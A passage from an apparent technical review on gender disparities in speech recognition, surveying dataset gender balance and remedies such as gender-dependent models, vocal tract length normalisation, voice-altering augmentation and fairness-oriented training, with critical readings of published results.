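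### Women's share of speech collections

Women are seldom absent from real speech collections, but their share varies with the source of the speech. In late 2019, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier surveyed 66 collections on OpenSLR, a website that offers speech data for free, for *Gender Representation in Open Source Speech Resources* (2020). Women were 53% of speakers in collections whose speech was recorded specifically for them, but only 32% in four small collections of existing material, such as talks. The survey was incomplete because 24 of the 66 collections gave no information about gender and only five gave the speaking time of women and men.

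Collections still in use follow a similar pattern. Women supply 465 of the 961 training hours in LibriSpeech, whose makers deliberately balanced it. Women are 534 of the 1,417 speakers (38%) in a sample of TED talks from MuST-C, a collection for training speech translation, according to *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025). Newer collections recorded for the purpose come closer to parity. Women are 53% of the 158,441 speakers in India's *VAANI* (2026) and 133 of the 283 in *Sagalee* (2025), a collection of Oromo speech.

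The gender balance of volunteer collections can be impossible to check. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that 98% of the Pashto speakers in Common Voice did not state their gender. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) counts recordings instead of speakers and finds that 42% have no gender label, while most of the labelled ones are by women. Both figures could be right if the few speakers who stated their gender made a large share of the recordings. Women may not have made most of the recordings overall, because many of the unlabelled ones sounded male when researchers listened to a random sample of 300.

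Test sets can be even more lopsided than training sets. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), a study of adding synthetic voices to training data, reports the counts for Hausa. The Fleurs test set has one recording by a man and hundreds by women, while the Common Voice test set has 180 by men and 34 by women. A gender gap measured on either set would be weak evidence about Hausa speakers in general.

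In their 2019 survey, Garnerin and colleagues found no mention of non-binary speakers in any collection. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) audits how collections record gender, including whether speakers could describe it in their own words or had to choose from a list.

Women's share of Whisper's original training data remains unknown, and outsiders can change the mix only when they fine-tune the model.

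## Separate models for women and men, and correcting for vocal tract length

Long before anyone trained a recogniser on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, engineers compensated for differences between women's and men's voices by changing the recogniser rather than the collection of recordings. Some trained a separate acoustic model for each gender, while others altered each speaker's spectrum so that one model would fit everyone.

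### Why a narrower model can help

A classical acoustic model represents each part of each phone as a distribution of MFCCs or similar features, usually a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell curves in many dimensions. If developers train the model on everyone, each distribution has to cover both women's and men's versions of a sound, so the distributions spread out and begin to overlap. Suppose women's formants are 20% higher than men's. A first formant at 600 Hz could then come from a woman saying a vowel that men say at 500 Hz, or from a man saying a different vowel.

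In the 1996 MIT thesis *A Frequency Warping Approach to Speaker Normalization*, Lee gives this overlap as one reason that recognisers trained on many people make more errors than those trained on one person. Another is that some speakers don't resemble anyone in the training data. Lee cites an earlier test in which a recogniser trained on 104 people had a WER of 4.3%, while recognisers trained individually for 12 people averaged 1.4%.

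Gender-dependent models are a small step from one model for everybody toward one for each person. A model for women doesn't have to allow for men's vowels, so it can describe each vowel more narrowly, but it is trained on fewer recordings. Developers can train each model from scratch on its share of the data, or train a shared model on all of it and adjust a copy for each gender.

### Separate models for broadcast news

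In *The 1997 HTK Broadcast News Transcription System*, Woodland, Hain and colleagues (1998) adapted a shared model into separate ones for women and men. Their Cambridge system transcribed American radio and television with a vocabulary of 65,000 words. They trained the shared model on 72 hours of news, about two thirds of it spoken by men, then split the recordings by gender and re-estimated only the centres of the Gaussians and their mixture weights.

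| Test speech | Shared model: women, men | Gap | Separate models: women, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, prepared | 13.9%, 9.7% | +4.2 | 12.5%, 9.9% | +2.6 |
| Clean, spontaneous | 29.0%, 25.3% | +3.7 | 28.1%, 24.3% | +3.8 |
| Low-fidelity sound | 41.6%, 38.3% | +3.3 | 37.3%, 35.7% | +1.6 |
| Background music | 39.4%, 25.3% | +14.1 | 36.5%, 24.6% | +11.9 |
| Other poor acoustics | 25.1%, 24.2% | +0.9 | 21.3%, 23.1% | −1.8 |
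| Non-native, clean, prepared | 24.1%, 25.7% | −1.6 | 23.0%, 25.9% | −2.9 |
| All other speech | 53.7%, 57.2% | −3.5 | 50.4%, 57.1% | −6.7 |
| Overall | 31.1%, 28.8% | +2.3 | 28.8%, 27.8% | +1.0 |

Separate models lowered the overall WER by 2.3 points for women and 1.0 for men, which cut the gap by more than half. Women gained more than men in every condition except clean spontaneous speech. Woodland and colleagues conclude that separate models largely made up for the shortage of women in the training data. The result fits the mismatch explanation, since the shared model was trained mostly on men's speech. However, the researchers tested each model only on speakers of the matching gender, which assumes the system always selects the right model, and they report no significance test for this comparison.

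The gap was 14 points with background music, but the shared model's gap was under one point in other poor acoustic conditions, so the music result may not support Tatman's suggestion that noise masks women's voices more easily. The women's and men's musical segments may have differed in some other way, such as how loud the music was.

Two earlier versions of the system give stronger evidence about training data. Woodland and colleagues started one from a model trained on people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud, then adapted it to broadcast news. According to them, the newspaper readings did not have the gender bias of the news recordings. The other version was trained on about 35 hours of news alone. On the same test, women's WER was 29.8% with the adapted newspaper model and 33.3% with the news-only model. The news-only model was slightly better overall, at 31.7% compared with 32.0%,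 so it must have been better for men.

Woodland and colleagues don't give men's error rates for these two versions, but the overall figures allow an estimate. The results in the table imply that women spoke about 35% of the test words, which puts men's WER at about 33.2% with the newspaper model and 30.8% with the news model. The gap therefore went from about −3.4 points to +2.5. The test speakers and their words were identical, so neither women's pitch nor their speaking style can explain the reversal on its own, and the training must have contributed. But the training differed in more than the share of women, since the newspaper model also had a separate version for each type of audio.

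### A gender switch inside one network

Separate models are wasteful when women's and men's speech have much in common. In *GDNN*, Konig and Morgan (1992) proposed a gender-dependent neural network that shares most of what it learns between women and men. *Modeling Consistency in a Speaker Independent Continuous Speech Recognition System*, by Konig, Morgan and colleagues, describes the design in detail. The network estimates the probability of each phone from nine neighbouring frames, and a hidden Markov model combines these probabilities into words.

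The network has 234 ordinary inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 69 outputs. Two more inputs indicate the speaker's gender and are set to 1 and 0 for a man, or 0 and 1 for a woman. Connecting them to the hidden units adds 2,000 weights to the existing 303,000 or so, an increase of less than 1%. Two separate networks of the same size would double the number of weights.

A second, much smaller network estimates the speaker's gender from the sentence. It takes the fundamental frequency and 12 numbers describing the average shape of the spectrum. The recogniser combines the two networks' estimates:

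P(phone and male | sound) = P(phone | male, sound) × P(male | sound)

It makes the same calculation for "female", finds the best sentence under each assumption and keeps the more probable of the two. The assumed gender stays the same for the whole sentence.

Konig and colleagues trained the system on recordings of 109 people and tested it on 600 sentences from Resource Management, a collection of spoken queries to a naval database.

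| Design | WER |
|---|---|
| One network for everyone | 10.6% |
| Two separate networks | 10.9% |
| Gender inputs connected to the outputs | 10.9% |
| Gender inputs connected to the hidden units | 10.2% |

The best design reduced errors by only 4%, which was not statistically significant. The abstract of Konig and Morgan's own paper does report a significant improvement when the network was properly integrated into the recogniser, but gives no error rates. Konig and colleagues write that the smaller gain was consistent with their results on other test sets. They also note that two separate networks had beaten the single network in the earlier work but did slightly worse here.

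A shortage of data may explain the disappointing result. Men spoke 2,830 of the training sentences and women 1,160, so a network trained only on women's speech had less than a third of the material. Konig and colleagues suggest that more balanced data might help. They don't report WER for women and men separately, so a benefit for women could be hidden in the average.

There are other ways to divide a model between women and men. Morgan and Konig (1992), in *Connectionist Gender Adaptation in a Hybrid Neural Network / Hidden Markov Model*, improved accuracy by combining gender-independent and gender-dependent training. Vu, Schultz and Povey, in *Modeling Gender Dependency in the Subspace GMM Framework*, used a type of Gaussian model with some parameters for the whole system and others for particular speech sounds. They gave each gender its own system-wide parameters and shared the rest. This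 lowered WER on a range of tasks by about as much as a method similar to VTLN.

The benefit can look much larger in a small experiment. Chang-young Lee, in *Comparison of Male/Female Speech Features and Improvement of Recognition Performance*, recorded 20 women and 20 men each saying 300 Korean words, and divided the recordings into a female group, a male group and two mixed groups. Gender-specific recognition had less than half the error rate of mixed recognition. If all four groups were the same size, however, the comparison doesn't account for the main disadvantage of separate models, which is that each is trained on fewer people. A single mixed model could be trained on all 40.

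### Choosing a model for each voice

A recogniser with two models needs a way to choose between them. One option is to run a gender classifier first. The small network built by Konig and colleagues identified the speaker's gender correctly in 98.3% of 600 test sentences. Another option is to run both models and keep the likelier result, which doesn't require a separate classifier but roughly doubles the computation.

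The Cambridge news system used a combination that needed less computation. It first transcribed each segment with the shared model, then measured how well the women's and men's models each matched that transcript. Choosing the better match mislabelled gender in 1–2% of frames. An earlier stage, which divided the broadcast into segments, made errors in 3–4% of frames, often labelling high-pitched male speech female and low-pitched female speech male. Woodland and colleagues corrected some of these errors with rules, such as relabelling a short "female" segment as male if it came between a male segment and a silence.

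Mistakes this rare hardly affect an average error rate. In the LibriSpeech experiment by Garnerin and colleagues, women's WER was 3.8 points higher when the training data were all male than when they were all female. If choosing the wrong model raised WER by the same amount, doing so for 2% of women would raise women's average by less than 0.1 points. But a speaker for whom the system always chose the wrong model would get the full 3.8-point increase.

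A woman with a deep voice may get a better transcript from the men's model, so choosing it for her isn't necessarily an error when the purpose is transcription. A system that keeps the likelier of the two models' results can make that choice without anyone stating a gender. Voices that fall between the two groups, which are common among non-binary speakers, may still fit neither model well. Narrower models could make recognition worse for people with such voices even while improving the averages for women and men.

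Adding more groups would reduce this problem but leave less data to train each model. Lee and Rose (1998) pointed out in *A Frequency Warping Approach to Speaker Normalization* that models become undertrained as the number of groups grows. They proposed changing the speech to suit the model instead.

### Stretching and compressing the spectrum

Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) relies on the tube model, in which a shorter vocal tract raises every formant by the same proportion. Multiplying all frequencies by a suitable number, the warp factor α, should therefore cancel the difference in length. In its simplest form the warping function is

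G(f) = αf

A factor below 1 compresses the spectrum and moves formants down, while a factor above 1 stretches it and moves them up.

Take a woman with a 14.5 cm vocal tract and a man with a 17.5 cm one. The ratio is 17.5/14.5, or about 1.21. Multiplying the man's formants by 1.21 would move them to the woman's positions, and multiplying hers by 0.83 would move them to his. In practice VTLN moves both towards a reference voice in between. If the reference tract is 16 cm long, the woman needs a factor of 14.5/16, about 0.91, and the man one of 17.5/16, about 1.09. Rounded to 0.90 and 1.10, the factors have this effect:

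| Formant | Woman, before and after | Man, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 603 → 543 Hz | 500 → 550 Hz |
| Second | 1,810 → 1,629 Hz | 1,500 → 1,650 Hz |
| Third | 3,017 → 2,716 Hz | 2,500 → 2,750 Hz |

A difference of 21% shrinks to about 1%. Real voices would match less closely, because each formant of each vowel needs a slightly different scaling factor.

Multiplying every frequency also moves the upper edge of the recording. Telephone speech sampled 8,000 times per second reaches 4,000 Hz. A factor of 0.88 squeezes it into 3,520 Hz and leaves the top of the range empty, while a factor of 1.12 pushes some of it past the limit. Lee therefore describes a function that bends at a frequency f0, here meaning a chosen point above the important formants and not the pitch of the voice:

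G(f) = αf, for f up to f0

G(f) = αf0 + (f − f0) × (fmax − αf0) / (fmax − f0), for f between f0 and fmax

With α = 0.90, a bend at 3,200 Hz and a maximum of 4,000 Hz, the warping compresses frequencies below the bend by 10% and stretches the range from 3,200 to 4,000 Hz to fill 2,880 to 4,000 Hz. Lee and Rose used only the straight-line version in their experiments.

A recogniser can correct for vocal tract length by changing its filterbank, without altering the recording or its spectrum. To compress the speech frequencies by 10%, it moves the filter normally centred on 1,000 Hz up to 1,111 Hz, and so treats energy at 1,111 Hz as if it were at 1,000 Hz.

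### Searching for the warp factor

Measuring someone's vocal tract from a recording is difficult, so Lee and Rose search for the factor that makes the speech fit the acoustic model best:

best α = the α that maximises P(Xα | model, W)

Here Xα is the sequence of features after warping by α, and W is the transcript. The recogniser tries 13 factors from 0.88 to 1.12, in steps of 0.02. It first produces a rough transcript without warping. It then matches each of the 13 warped versions to this transcript, keeps the most likely one, and runs recognition again on that version to get the final transcript.

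The training recordings need warping too, but choosing their warping factors requires a model that hasn't been trained yet. Lee and Rose therefore train a model on half the speakers, use it to choose a factor for each speaker in the other half, then swap the halves and repeat. They then train a final model on all the warped recordings.

They tested VTLN on strings of one to seven digits, recorded over long-distance telephone lines in shopping malls across the United States. The training set had 341 women and 372 men, and the test set had 307 women and 289 men who spoke 13,185 digits.

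| Method | WER |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.4% |
| Ordinary model with twice as many Gaussians | 3.2% |
| Separate models for women and men | 2.9% |
| VTLN with 3 possible factors | 2.9% |
| VTLN with 13 possible factors | 2.7% |

Separating women from men lowered the WER by 0.5 points. The separate models had twice as many parameters as the ordinary one, but doubling the Gaussians in the ordinary model lowered the WER by only 0.2 points, so the division by gender evidently helped in itself.

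VTLN did slightly better than the separate models, with half the parameters and no gender labels. Lee and Rose call its advantage significant, but the difference is about 26 digits out of 13,185, and they report no statistical test. On one of the two types of telephone handset, the separate models were marginally better, with an error rate of 2.3% compared with 2.4%. VTLN matched the separate models even with only three factors to choose from, which suggests that a few rough groups based on the sound of the voice work about as well as two based on gender.

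The search chose factors that averaged 0.94 for women and 1.00 for men, a ratio of 1.06, which is smaller than the 1.21 that anatomy would suggest. The search finds the best match to a model rather than measuring the vocal tract. The starting model had already been trained on both high and low formants, so moving either group very far may have done little to improve the match. The average for all speakers was also below 1. Lee and Rose suspect that compression brings in useful frequencies that the filters would otherwise discard, which would favour low factors for everyone.

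Short recordings make the estimate less stable. In a second collection, with about 100 recordings from each of 22 people, men's factors were always higher on average than women's. But men's factors were between 1% and almost 7.5% higher when they said three to seven digits than when they said one or two. Silence makes up more of a short recording, and Lee and Rose suggest that it may have distorted the search. For most speakers, the factors for short recordings had a standard deviation below 0.04, which is two steps of the search.

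Lee and Rose report error rates by handset, not gender, so their results don't show whether VTLN narrowed the gap between women and men. In the British test by Kathania and colleagues, VTLN narrowed the gap slightly, as expected if mismatched formants contribute to it, but the women's 2,864 words had only about seven fewer errors.

VTLN has an advantage over separate models when a voice falls between the two groups, because it can give the speaker an intermediate factor. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, warns that the words in speech are bound up with the speaker's identity, accent and emotion, so crude attempts to remove a sensitive trait often damage the rest. VTLN is a milder intervention because it changes only one number per speaker. It leaves pitch contours, voice quality and pronunciation largely intact, so it can't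 correct for a mismatch in any of those.

### Adapting to the individual speaker

Other methods adjust the acoustic model to one person without assuming that vocal tract length is what matters. The best known is maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR). It moves the centres of the model's Gaussians by a common rule:

new centre = A × old centre + b

The program chooses the matrix A and the vector b so that the adjusted model best fits the speaker's voice recordings. Because many Gaussians share A and b, a few sounds from a speaker also improve the model's description of sounds the speaker has not yet said.

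MLLR can correct for an accent or a poor microphone as well as for high formants, but it needs more speech than VTLN. With 39 features per frame, MLLR has to estimate 1,560 numbers for a full matrix and vector, while VTLN estimates one warp factor. Woodland and colleagues used a restricted matrix with fewer numbers and pooled similar segments to get enough speech. Like VTLN, their method relied on a first transcript, so errors in that transcript could make the adjustment less accurate.

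In the Cambridge news system, gender-dependent models and one round of MLLR together lowered WER from 28.1% to 24.6% on one test and from 21.4% to 18.0% on another. Later, more elaborate rounds of MLLR gained at most 0.3 points. Woodland and colleagues don't split these results by gender. The need for enough speech could put some women at a disadvantage. Garnerin and colleagues suggested that this is why French broadcasts had a gender gap among occasional speakers but not among anchors.

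By the late 1990s, developers were combining these methods. *The 1998 HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Niesler and colleagues, 1999) describes the Cambridge group's telephone recogniser, which included VTLN. Goldwater and colleagues analysed two systems from 2004 that used gender-dependent models, VTLN and MLLR together. Both still had error rates about 3 percentage points higher for men than for women.

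### Why end-to-end networks mostly do without these steps

Fucci and colleagues associate gender-dependent models with classical recognisers and their neural hybrids. They observed in 2023 that work on end-to-end networks had not explicitly addressed gender bias. Part of the reason is probably that separate models cannot learn from each other's training data. In the LibriSpeech experiment by Garnerin and colleagues, adding men's readings to a training set of women's improved recognition of women. A network trained only on women's speech would lose that benefit, and developers would have to train and run a second network for men.

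A large network may also learn to make the adjustment itself. Attanasio and colleagues found that Whisper's internal representations distinguish women from men, so later layers could in principle treat the two groups differently, much as Konig and Morgan's network did with its gender inputs. But the network may not learn the right adjustment, especially if its training data included few high voices. Making a model larger doesn't by itself make normalisation unnecessary either. When Lee enlarged the classical digit model from 8 to 24 Gaussians per mixture, VTLN still removed 20% to 25% of the errors.

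The standard forms of VTLN and MLLR are awkward for live captions because they need a first transcript before they can produce the final one. Lee and Rose tested a faster method that chooses the warp factor from the sound alone, and it raised WER only from 2.7% to 2.9%. Developers of neural recognisers have more often used warping during training, changing recordings at random to train the network on more kinds of voice.

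Making a modern network gender-dependent has brought little benefit. *Gender domain adaptation for automatic speech recognition task* describes a recogniser trained on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech and then fine-tuned on women's or men's speech. WER fell by up to about 5% for men and 3% for women, and the researchers saw no substantial gain overall. If these are relative reductions, a WER of 5% for both groups would become 4.75% for men and 4.85% for women. LibriSpeech is almost balanced by gender, so the original network had already been trained on plenty of speech from both groups, which left less for separate versions to correct than in the news recordings from 1997.

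Developers can now adapt a network to each group with less computation by training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the rest unchanged. This resembles Konig and Morgan's compromise, which combined a large shared network with a few gender-specific weights. Herron and colleagues' phoneme experiments suggest placing the adapter in the early layers, where training on one gender made the most difference. In those experiments, however, balanced training nearly always worked better overall.

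A fair test of such adapters would include adapters of the same size trained on both women and men. Otherwise, a general benefit of extra training could look like a benefit of separating women from men. When ElGhazaly and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on men's recordings alone, women's WER still fell by 3.2 points.

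## Altered training audio and fairness training in neural recognisers

Random warping treats women's and men's recordings alike, so a training set that is mostly male stays mostly male. Newer methods address gender directly by adding artificial women's voices to the training data, changing the network's training objective, or editing the gender information inside the network.

A good remedy for recognition errors on women's speech lowers women's WER without raising men's. A smaller gap between the two rates is not enough, because the gap also shrinks when recognition of men's speech gets worse.

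### Giving men's recordings a female voice

Fucci and colleagues trained their network on 504 hours of TED talks, about 70% of them by men. During training, they altered the pitch and formants of randomly chosen recordings. They made a new selection on each pass through the data, so the same sentence might appear once in the speaker's own voice and later in a voice an octave higher.

To change the pitch, the program measures f0 throughout the recording and finds the median. It then draws a new median at random from a normal distribution. For a female voice the distribution has a mean of 250 Hz and a standard deviation of 17 Hz, and for a male voice 140 Hz and 20 Hz. Finally, it multiplies every f0 value by

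α = new median / old median

If a man's median is 125 Hz and the target is 250 Hz, α is 2, so a rise from 110 to 140 Hz becomes one from 220 to 280 Hz. The program moves the vocal-fold pulses closer together without stretching the spectrum, so the formants stay in place. Both targets are well above the Australian averages, but those averages came from people reading aloud, and speakers on stage tend to use a wider range of pitch.

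To change the formants, the program scales the sampling frequency by 1.2 for a female voice or 0.8 for a male one. This shifts every frequency and changes the length of the recording, like playing a tape too fast or too slowly. The program then restores the pitch and length, so only the formants change. A man's first formant at 500 Hz moves to 600 Hz, very close to the 603 Hz of the average woman in the tube model.

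Fucci and colleagues tried two policies for choosing what to alter. Under one, called Random, the program alters half of all recordings and picks the target gender by chance, regardless of the speaker's gender. It changes both pitch and formants if the target is the other gender, but only pitch if the target is the speaker's own gender. The altered half is 50% female and the unaltered half 30%, so 40% of the training speech sounds female.

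The policy called Opposite alters recordings only towards the other gender. Men's recordings have a 70% chance of getting a female voice and women's a 30% chance of getting a male one. With these probabilities, 70% of the speech would sound female, made up of women's unaltered recordings (70% of 30%, or 21% of the total) and men's altered recordings (70% of 70%, or 49%). The researchers write that Opposite balances the data perfectly, but if the program worked as they describe, it reversed the imbalance.

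### Results on the two sets of TED talks

The table gives women's WER, then men's. Generic warping is vocal tract length perturbation, a random version of VTLN that warps each recording by up to 10%. The last two rows show simplified versions of Random.

| Training audio | 12 talks: women, men | Gap | 27 talks: women, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8.72%, 6.59% | +2.13 | 8.51%, 10.79% | −2.28 |
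| Generic warping | 9.04%, 7.61% | +1.43 | 8.61%, 11.03% | −2.42 |
| Opposite | 8.40%, 7.02% | +1.38 | 7.70%, 10.59% | −2.89 |
| Random | 8.10%, 6.62% | +1.48 | 7.67%, 10.50% | −2.83 |
| Random, pitch only | 8.33%, 6.62% | +1.71 | 7.98%, 10.58% | −2.60 |
| Random, pitch only, within own gender | 8.33%, 6.97% | +1.36 | 8.46%, 10.86% | −2.40 |

Random significantly lowered women's WER on both sets, by a relative 7% on the 12 talks and 10% on the 27 talks. Men's WER hardly changed on the 12 talks and fell slightly on the 27. The gap between women and men narrowed on the 12 talks but widened on the 27, because women already had fewer errors there and improved more than men. The wider gap is no reason to reject the method, since neither group was worse off.

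Comparing only the gaps on the 12 talks would favour the wrong methods. Generic warping, Opposite and the last version in the table all narrowed the gap more than Random did, but they also raised men's WER, and generic warping raised women's too. Generic warping has helped with other problems, such as children's speech and languages with few recordings, but it never moves a man's formants all the way to a woman's and does not increase women's share of the data.

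Men's WER under Opposite rose significantly on the 12 talks, from 6.59% to 7.02%, possibly because of the reversed imbalance. It fell slightly on the 27 talks.

Women's gains under Random support the training-mismatch explanation of the gender gap. A man's altered recording still has his words, hesitations and accent, so the network cannot learn women's speaking habits from it. Women's lower error rate must come from exposure to more female-sounding voices, or simply from more varied training data. The last row of the table helps to separate these two explanations, because changing pitch only within the speaker's own gender adds variety without adding female voices. On the 27 talks, this did almost nothing for women, as training mismatch predicts. On the 12 talks, however, it lowered their error rate by 0.39 points, compared with 0.62 under Random, so variety alone may explain much of the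 improvement there.

The recogniser already made fewer errors for women than for men on the 27 talks, but adding female-sounding voices to its training audio reduced the errors for women further. A recogniser can therefore have too few suitable examples of women's voices even when its overall error rate is higher for men.

Pitch contributed more than formants. When Fucci and colleagues left the formants unchanged, women kept about 63% of their improvement on each set, while men's results barely changed. In the experiments on digits spoken by children, correcting formants helped far more than correcting pitch, but a child's formants differ more from a man's than a woman's do.

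The researchers also grouped the test segments by average pitch. Random reduced errors by about 10% or more at 200 to 230 Hz and 270 to 280 Hz for women, and at 100 to 110, 180 and 220 Hz for men. They point out that several of these pitches are unusual for the speaker's gender and therefore rare in the original training data. But men's results got worse at around 170 Hz and much better at 180 Hz, and some ranges contain few words, so part of the variation is probably noise.

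All of this evidence comes from 39 talks. Every row of the table uses the same talks, so differences between speakers cannot explain the improvements, but other speakers might benefit more or less. The method also requires a gender label for each training speaker. Where labels are missing, Fucci and colleagues suggest inferring gender from pitch, which would mislabel some deep-voiced women and high-voiced men.

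### Penalising different answers for altered voices

Altered recordings can also serve as matched pairs. Sarı (2021), in *Learning Speech Embeddings for Speaker Adaptation and Speech Understanding*, imagines that every speaker has a twin of the other gender who says the same words in the same way. A fair recogniser should transcribe both identically. Researchers call the twin's recording a counterfactual because it represents speech that did not happen.

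Sarı created the twins with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a recording's spectrum together with a gender label and then reconstructs both. Switching the label before compression produces a version of the recording for the other gender. The recogniser then learns from the original recording and its transcript, with an added penalty for inconsistency:

loss = transcription loss + λ × (log P(character | original) − log P(character | twin))²

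Training sums the penalty over the possible characters and the frames. The weight λ sets how much consistency matters compared with accuracy. The penalty depends only on how closely the two answers match, so it can be low even when both are wrong.

Sarı tested this on LibriSpeech and on CORAAL, the interviews in African American English. The results are given as character error rates (CER), which count wrong letters instead of wrong words. In some experiments, the twin differed in age or education instead of gender.

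| Collection | Twin differs in | λ | Women's CER | Men's CER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | No penalty | 0 | 10.6% | 8.9% | +1.7 |
| LibriSpeech | Gender | 300 | 10.2% | 8.8% | +1.4 |
| LibriSpeech | Gender | 500 | 10.9% | 9.5% | +1.4 |
| CORAAL | No penalty | 0 | 32.6% | 44.0% | −11.4 |
| CORAAL | Age | 200 | 31.2% | 41.6% | −10.4 |
| CORAAL | Education | 200 | 33.3% | 42.4% | −9.1 |
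| CORAAL | Age | 1,000 | 87.0% | 86.8% | +0.2 |

With a weight of 300, the penalty lowered both women's and men's error rates on LibriSpeech and narrowed the gap slightly. Women's error rate fell by only 0.4 points, and the dissertation gives no significance test for women's results alone. A weight of 500 gave the same gap but more errors for both groups. In the last row, the gap almost vanishes because the recogniser gets about 87% of characters wrong for both women and men.

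On CORAAL, gender twins narrowed the gap between women and men only when the weight exceeded 100, and they widened it at most of the smaller weights that Sarı tried.

Comparing each recording with its twin also tests directly how much the voice matters. On CORAAL, giving speakers the other gender's voice changed the ordinary recogniser's CER by less than 0.1 points on average, judging by the published plot, whereas real women and men differed by 11.4 points. This could mean that the sound of the voice explains almost none of the gap, or that the auto-encoder changed the voices too little. Sarı notes that the two versions of a recording are hard to tell apart in a plot of their spectra, and publishes no listening test of whether the twins sounded like the other gender.

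Lin and colleagues, in their survey of fairness in speech technology, object more generally that changing a voice with software can also disturb its rhythm and intonation, so that the counterfactual recording differs from the original in more than gender. They add that speakers who agreed to appear in a speech collection did not necessarily agree to have the gender or accent of their voices changed.

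### Gender-swapped copies for Whisper

Modern voice conversion can make more convincing copies of a recording in a voice of the other gender. ElGhazaly and colleagues used XTTS-v2 to reproduce the words of each Fair-Speech recording in the voice of a speaker of the other gender. In one version of their experiment, they simply added these copies to the data for fine-tuning Whisper small.

In another version, they used the pairs for contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent a recording and its gender-swapped copy similarly, and recordings of different sentences differently. For each recording, the program compares the copy with three other sentences:

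contrastive loss = −log( e^(s/τ) / sum of e^(similarity/τ) over all four )

Here s is the similarity to the copy, and τ is set to 0.1. If the similarity is 0.8 for the copy and 0.5 for each of the others, the loss is 0.14. If all four are equally similar, it rises to 1.39. The total loss mixes this with the ordinary transcription loss:

total loss = (1 − α) × transcription loss + α × contrastive loss

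The table gives women's WER, then men's. The high learning rate is a hundred times the low one. EdAcc contains conversations in many English accents. CognoSpeak has recordings of 60 people talking to a computerised interviewer, and two thirds of them have dementia or mild cognitive impairment.

| Fine-tuning | Learning rate | Fair-Speech | EdAcc | CognoSpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.06%, 15.23% | 29.11%, 31.34% | 20.08%, 21.14% |
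| All original recordings | High | 5.22%, 8.39% | 39.06%, 40.83% | 43.59%, 42.23% |
| Contrastive, α = 0.05 | High | 5.24%, 9.31% | 36.82%, 37.67% | 46.26%, 43.11% |
| Equal amounts from women and men | Low | 5.71%, 10.14% | 26.33%, 29.13% | 16.58%, 17.54% |
| With gender-swapped copies | Low | 5.45%, 9.90% | 26.80%, 29.48% | 17.60%, 18.65% |
| Contrastive, α = 0.2 | Low | 5.61%, 10.08% | 26.33%, 29.08% | 19.27%, 20.80% |

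Every version improved recognition of both women and men on Fair-Speech, with larger gains for men, whose speech had been recognised less accurately. Gender-swapped copies also improved recognition of both groups on EdAcc and CognoSpeak, but worsened it on LibriSpeech, by 1.1 points for women and 1.4 for men.

ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning gives stable improvements across different kinds of speech. But the difference in learning rates that made their test of balancing hard to interpret also affects this comparison. The two versions trained at the high rate had the largest gains on Fair-Speech and much worse results elsewhere, although only one of them used contrastive learning. The three trained at the low rate had similar results, whatever method they used. No version was trained on all the original recordings at the low rate, so the results cannot show that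 gender-swapped voices helped more than ordinary fine-tuning.

The contrastive version trained at the high rate had the smallest gap on EdAcc, 0.85 points, but it raised men's errors by 20% and women's by 26%. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the change in the worse-served group's error rate as well as the gap.

### Giving more weight to the group with the most errors

Developers can also leave the recordings alone and change how much each group counts during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. If men supply 70% of the speech, that average is

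0.7 × men's loss + 0.3 × women's loss

so an improvement for men counts more than twice as much as an equal improvement for women. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the larger of the two losses instead:

max(men's loss, women's loss)

The program keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. If men had the higher loss, as they probably would on Fair-Speech, the method would raise their weight. It might keep raising it to little effect if men's errors came from something weighting cannot fix, such as poor recordings.

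Tests of this approach in speech recognition have mostly concerned accents. *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) combines group DRO with two other fairness methods and ordinary training. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this lowered the average WER across equally weighted accent groups by 9.7% for Whisper and 7.8% for SeamlessM4T. According to Lin and colleagues, the gap between the best- and worst-recognised of the 26 accents narrowed only in some configurations. They also describe a method that minimises the largest difference in loss between women and men, but it is for recognising emotions rather than words.

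A simpler way to give a group more weight is to train on more of its speech. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried this on a recogniser for Amazon's voice assistant in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*. They had no information about individual speakers, so they defined the worst-served group by ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category. Recordings from those ZIP codes made up 0.8% of the training data. Raising the share to 9%, with transcripts produced by a stronger recogniser, lowered the group's WER by 5% and raised everyone else's by 1.6%. The relative gap fell from 56% to 46%.

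Dheram and colleagues got better results by adding two inputs that indicated which group a speaker belonged to, much like the gender inputs in Konig and Morgan's 1992 network. The group's WER fell by 10%, with the same small loss of accuracy for everyone else, and the relative gap fell to 38.5%. Combining the two methods brought no further gain. The result is indirect evidence about gender, but it counts against the assumption that a fair recogniser must ignore a speaker's group.

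Both methods need speakers to be grouped, and the labels "woman" and "man" fit some voices badly. Dheram and colleagues also sorted speakers into 50 clusters by the sound of their voices. The clusters in which the recogniser was least confident contained 10% of speakers and had a WER 65% higher than the rest, a larger difference than they had found using ZIP codes. In *Towards Fair Speech Recognition* (2026), Jahan, Thebaud and colleagues used similar clusters instead of demographic labels to decide which speech to weight more heavily. They report a significant improvement in racial fairness on three recognisers. Such clusters could give weight to voices between the typical female and male ranges without anyone having to label them.

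### Hiding gender from the network

Adversarial training takes the opposite approach and tries to remove information about the speaker from the network's internal representation of speech. Developers add a classifier that learns to tell groups of speakers apart. Normally, the training signal passed back from this classifier would adjust the network's earlier layers to make the classifier more accurate. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of that signal, so the earlier layers learn to make the groups harder to tell apart.

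In *FairASR*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this method on Fair-Speech, which has labels for gender, age, ethnicity and other traits. They first trained a network to produce similar representations for a recording and a partly masked copy of it. In the fair version, they also used a reversed signal to discourage the network from grouping speakers by trait. They then trained both versions to transcribe speech.

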